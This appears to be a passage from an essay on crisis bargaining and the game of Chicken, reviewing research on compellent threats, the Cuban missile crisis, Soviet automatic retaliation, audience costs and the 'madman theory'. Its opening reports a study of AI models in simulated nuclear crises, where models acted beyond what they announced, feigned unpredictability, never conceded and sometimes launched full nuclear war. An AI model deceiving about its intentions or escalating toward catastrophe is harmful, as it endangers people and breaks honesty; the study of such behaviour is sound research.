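| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when little was at stake. Once the crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it.

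In games with a deadline, the same reputation helped GPT-5.2 surprise its opponents. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

Predicting opponents' actions well wasn't enough to win. Payne scored actions on a scale that goes up to 1,000 for full nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's predictions were off by an average of 97 points, compared with 85 for Claude and 149 for Gemini. But GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and it lost all four of those games.

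Gemini tried to benefit from seeming irrational. It described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait", and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won 4 of its 12 games against the other models. Its threats may have been less effective because opponents could not count on being spared if they yielded.

Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. The options included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they considered any concession ruinous to their reputations.

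Each model played only 12 games against the others, and Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the reversal. The simulation included random accidents that made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen. Both times GPT-5.2 launched a full nuclear war, it had chosen a very aggressive action and an accident escalated it further. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

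The games also differed from Chicken in that every game had a winner, even if it ended in nuclear war. If the models cared only about winning, they had as little reason to avoid disaster as the two drivers who cared only about the difference between their payoffs. The models may have cared about more than winning, but a record of wins and losses can't show how much they would have lost by refusing to yield.

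## Threats and commitment in crises between states

The language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never made a concession, but real governments do, sometimes secretly. Political scientists have studied real crises for evidence that commitment, recklessness and threats work as Schelling's theory implies, and have found less than one would expect from the game of Chicken.

### Why the record is hard to read

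Leaders usually keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail, or when not carrying it out would hurt them badly, so the threats on record are not a fair sample. Successful deterrence is even harder to study, because when a threat prevents an attack, historians can't be sure that the other side ever meant to attack. The political scientist Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, points out that some of the most important deterrent threats work without anyone stating them.

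Success rates can also mislead because they don't measure how much a state gains. In a hypothetical example from a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both get their way half the time. Their threats succeed equally often, but strong states get 45 percent on average and weak states get 15 percent.

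When a war ends soon after a threat, the threat may not be the reason. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* argues that Stalin's death probably had more to do with the end of the Korean War than American nuclear threats did.

There are no Raven's test scores for the leaders in these crises, either. Datasets record a state's military spending, weapons and form of government, but not how well its leaders reason or predict.

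### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes President John Kennedy's warning on September 4 that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviets put offensive missiles there. The warning came too late, because Khrushchev had already decided to send them. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy later said that the administration had issued the warning to satisfy critics at home and had not seriously expected the Soviets to do anything so crazy.

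By October 16 Kennedy knew about the missiles and regretted the warning. He told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. The warning had made yielding worse for him without influencing Khrushchev's choice.

The warning still didn't bind Kennedy to a specific response. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara noted that the administration had only said it would act, which could mean surveillance and a blockade. Senator Richard Russell wanted an invasion. If the United States had destroyed the missiles, Khrushchev would have had nothing to give up and could only have chosen whether to retaliate. On October 22 Kennedy instead demanded that the Soviets withdraw the missiles, and announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba as a first step.

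Under the quarantine, Khrushchev could avoid a clash by holding back his ships and removing the missiles. Kennedy could also avoid one by letting a ship through, so he had not bound himself as a driver in Chicken does by throwing away the steering wheel. The quarantine was closer to Schelling's example of rocking a boat, since neither leader could be sure of controlling what happened at sea.

According to Sechser, the most explicit American threat came in a private meeting between the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. A threat is more binding when more people hear it, so a private one is easier to abandon. But privacy also makes it easier for the other side to give in, because it can do so without public humiliation.

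Khrushchev removed the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove obsolete American missiles from Turkey. He hid the second promise because he didn't want allies to think the United States would trade away their protection. It therefore looked to the public as if only Khrushchev had swerved, though both leaders had given something up.

Both sides had also tried to move first. Khrushchev expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any evidence of missiles until after the congressional elections in November, when the missiles would be ready to fire and too dangerous to attack. The Americans acted before he could finish. Robert Kennedy worried that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would announce the missiles just before the president's speech and so commit the Soviets to keeping them. He suggested making a quick statement first.

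Chicken captures the danger of the Cuban missile crisis but leaves out much of how it ended. The two governments had days to think, could talk privately, and could trade missiles in Cuba for missiles in Turkey, which were not part of the original dispute. They also had to consider allies and voters. John and Robert Kennedy agreed that the president would have been impeached if he had done nothing, so yielding would have hurt him badly even before he made any threat. He also could not avoid the contest by refusing to take part because, as Schelling observed, a government that declines a public invitation to play Chicken has in effect played and lost.

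### Automatic retaliation

A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, just as Selten's chain-store owner gains nothing by fighting a competitor in the last town. An enemy who realizes this may doubt that the country would retaliate. One answer is a machine that retaliates without human approval.

The Soviet Union considered but rejected a fully automatic system called Dead Hand, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* It instead built a less drastic one, Perimeter, which came online in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. According to Gizmodo, Perimeter checked whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and whether its link to the war room still worked. If the link worked, Perimeter waited between 15 minutes and an hour. If the link was dead,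 someone in an underground bunker could launch the missiles. That person could presumably also refuse, which made retaliation less certain but gave some protection against a false alarm.

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who both knew the Perimeter system, said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to Wired, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who sees signs of an incoming attack has only minutes to decide whether to launch. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, but waiting during a real attack could leave him unable to respond.

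Suppose a leader warned of a nuclear attack counts starting a war by mistake as a loss of 100 and failing to retaliate as a loss of 10. He should launch only if he is more than 91 percent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would retaliate for him nine times in ten, his expected loss from waiting through a real attack falls from 10 to 1, and he should launch only if he is more than 99 percent sure. Perimeter was supposed to give a leader more time to think, whereas players in Kokotajlo's commitment races bind themselves sooner and think less.

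Perimeter could do this in secret because Soviet leaders knew about it, but it could not deter an American president who, unaware of it, would have left it out when estimating the risk of retaliation for a first strike. The Soviets kept it secret because they feared the United States would try to disable it, so revealing the commitment could have made it easier to undo. Experts began publishing articles about it only in the early 1990s. The account of its purpose comes partly from people who had worked on it and had reason to present it as a safeguard.

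### Why stronger states' threats often fail

An analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies compares a strong state to the driver of the larger car in Chicken. That driver has less to fear from a crash and so puts more pressure on the other driver. By this reasoning, strong states' threats should succeed more often.

Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another, such as withdrawal from a territory, and threatened force if the other refused. He calls these "compellent" threats, as opposed to deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are. He counted a threat as successful if the target fully complied.

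| | Number of threats | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other cases | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilized or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did not | 48 | 12.5% |

Challengers who display forces succeed much more often, perhaps because the display convinces the target that they are serious. But challengers who mobilize may already have been the most willing to fight, and troops at the border make it easier to take what was demanded. Mobilizing also isn't a binding commitment, because the challenger can withdraw the troops.

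Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that strong states' threats can fail because the target worries about its reputation. Suppose a small country would lose 4 by giving up a province and 10 by fighting. It should give up the province if no more demands would follow. But if yielding would bring two more demands of the same size, it would lose 12 in total, so it should fight. The challenger could avoid this by demanding less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states find it harder to judge how much the target values its reputation. The target is like the chain-store owner who fights the first rival to discourage the rest.

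Strong states may also fail more often because they ask for more, as in the Duck of Minerva example.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) found that compellent threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states, even after they tried to correct for how states choose their disputes. They argue that such threats work best if the challenger could seize the disputed item and if carrying out the threat would do it little harm, and that a nuclear strike meets neither condition. They allow that nuclear weapons may still be useful for deterrence.

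In a later book, Sechser and Fuhrmann used a different count, in which threats succeeded less often overall. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent.

Other researchers disagree. Sechser cites a 2009 study by Beardsley and Asal in which states with a nuclear advantage won crises more often. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley questions whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results depend on which state they label the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States is the challenger if the crisis starts with its demand that the missiles leave, but not if it starts with the Soviets sending them. He also objects that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias the comparison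 with other states.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of this debate have neglected how states choose whether to enter a crisis. A state that expects to lose will usually stay out. Those that enter are well matched in capability and commitment, so the nuclear balance can't predict who will win, and the outcome depends on what they signal during the crisis. The nuclear balance can matter more when a threat surprises the target, because the target had no chance to avoid the crisis, but such cases are rare.

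### The price of backing down

The political scientist James Fearon proposed in 1994 that elected leaders can bind themselves just by making a threat in public. If voters punish leaders who back down, which Fearon called "audience costs", the threat becomes more credible. Like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, this punishment gives a leader more to lose by yielding. Fearon concluded that democracies should tend to prevail in crises, though he recognized that war could follow if both sides bound themselves this way.

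With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, a driver must lose more than 9 extra points for swerving before he prefers a certain crash. Voters would therefore have to hurt a leader almost as much as a war would. A smaller punishment could be enough if standing firm only risked war.

In Sechser's data, democracies' threats succeeded 40.0 percent of the time and other states' threats 42.1 percent, which gives Fearon's theory little support. Snyder and Borghard examined individual crises since 1945 and found no clear case in which the public opposed force, the leader threatened it anyway, and voters then punished the leader for not following through. Leaders usually left themselves a way out by being vague about what they would do and when. Snyder and Diesing's older study of twentieth-century crises found no threats that created a commitment the leader did not already have.

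The Suez crisis of 1956 is the closest thing to a direct test. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the canal, Britain and France demanded that he let their forces occupy positions along it. He refused. They attacked but stopped within days under American financial pressure, without getting what they demanded. In a September poll, 49 percent of British respondents opposed an ultimatum and 34 percent supported one. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned two months later because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

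British public opinion may even have made the threat less credible. Nasser saw films of an antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square and canceled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

President Jimmy Carter lost support after failing to free American hostages in Iran, but many voters had wanted tougher action before he threatened it. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had broken his word.

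These cases may be unrepresentative. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* explains that rational leaders rarely make empty threats when they expect voters to punish them severely, so the empty threats on record may come from leaders who expected little punishment. In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz avoided this problem by asking people about imaginary leaders. People disapproved of leaders who backed down, whatever they thought of the policy. Snyder and Borghard reply that a survey makes a broken threat more noticeable than the news usually does.

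Albert Wolf, who teaches international relations, argues that audience costs helped bring down Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, after he failed to deliver on his threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But voters may have been punishing him for a disappointing war rather than for breaking his word.

Audience costs thus seem to be real but not very useful as a tactic. Kennedy worried about them during the missile crisis, but he tried to limit them rather than increase them to bind himself. Khrushchev seems to have hardly noticed them. One of his assistants later said it had never occurred to anyone that publicizing the Turkish part of the deal would make things harder for the White House.

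### A reputation for madness

President Richard Nixon believed that a leader could gain by seeming unstable enough to carry out a threat that no sensible person would. According to an article on Tufts University's website, his attempts to use this "madman theory" won no concessions.

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2020) tested the theory using a measure of how often news reports described leaders as mad. Her corrected results cover 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders and 759 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Leaders with a reputation for madness were more likely to become targets in disputes, especially if the reputation was strong. When leaders with a strong reputation started a dispute, their targets were more likely to respond with force. A slight reputation made a forceful response less likely, but only if the leader's country had less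 than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

In the main results, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with force when another state started a dispute.

The results for strong reputations rest on few cases, since only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had one. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the results on who became a target. News reports may also call leaders mad because those leaders are already in conflict, although McManus controlled for recent disputes and measured each reputation a year earlier.

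She suggests that targets resist a madman because they don't trust him to leave them alone if they give in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise argue that a coercer has to convince its target both that it will punish refusal and that it won't punish compliance. Making the threat more credible can make the promise of restraint less so. Pauly calls this the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion*, according to Brown University's description of the book.

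In Chicken, suppose the players crash with probability r if she goes straight, and with probability s even if she swerves. Her average payoff is 1 − 11r for going straight, as before, and −1 − 9s for swerving.

| Chance of a crash even if she swerves | Chance of a crash if she goes straight, above which she should swerve |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 80% |

If a driver in Chicken is so erratic that his opponent faces the same risk whether or not she swerves, she gains nothing by swerving. A driver who has thrown out his steering wheel avoids this problem because he can't turn to follow her.

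Survey evidence is more favorable to the madman strategy. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but does the leader significant political harm at home. People answering a survey don't face the consequences of a war, so the advantages could be larger or smaller in a real crisis.

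The idea has recently come back into favor. Latham (2026) writes that the White House seems to treat unpredictability as a strategic asset, with tariffs and military threats that appear and disappear. Spotmedia's *Why the madman theory doesn't help Trump* argues that this has not worked, because President Trump's threats over Greenland pressured NATO without bringing compliance, and India responded to tariff threats by strengthening its ties with China and the European Union. This evidence consists of commentators' readings of a few recent events and has the same problems as the rest of the record.

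### Judgment in a crisis

A leader's reputation for madness shows what others believe about him, not how well he thinks. An LSE blog post about an earlier version of McManus's paper warns that real madness is likely to cause strategic errors, even if seeming mad sometimes helps. The economist Sandeep Baliga told Kellogg Insight that a successful "madman" has to be clever, because he must do something crazy if others defy him and be accommodating if they don't.

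In some crises, leaders clearly did predict badly. Gromyko told Khrushchev that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a "political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead without consulting any experts on the country. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, made a similar mistake in a border dispute with China. He published his uncompromising letters to the Chinese government and moved troops into the disputed territory, believing that China was unlikely to attack and that India would win if it did. In October 1962, China attacked and drove the Indian forces out.

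Both men might have done better with more accurate predictions. Nehru in particular had made his position public without correctly judging whether the other side would yield. But historians pay special attention to misjudgments that end in disaster, and a leader who misjudges an opponent without suffering for it may look shrewd. Governments also rely on advisers and officials, so how well a government reasons depends only partly on its leader's ability. To find out whether more capable leaders do better, researchers would have to measure ability without using the crisis's outcome as evidence.
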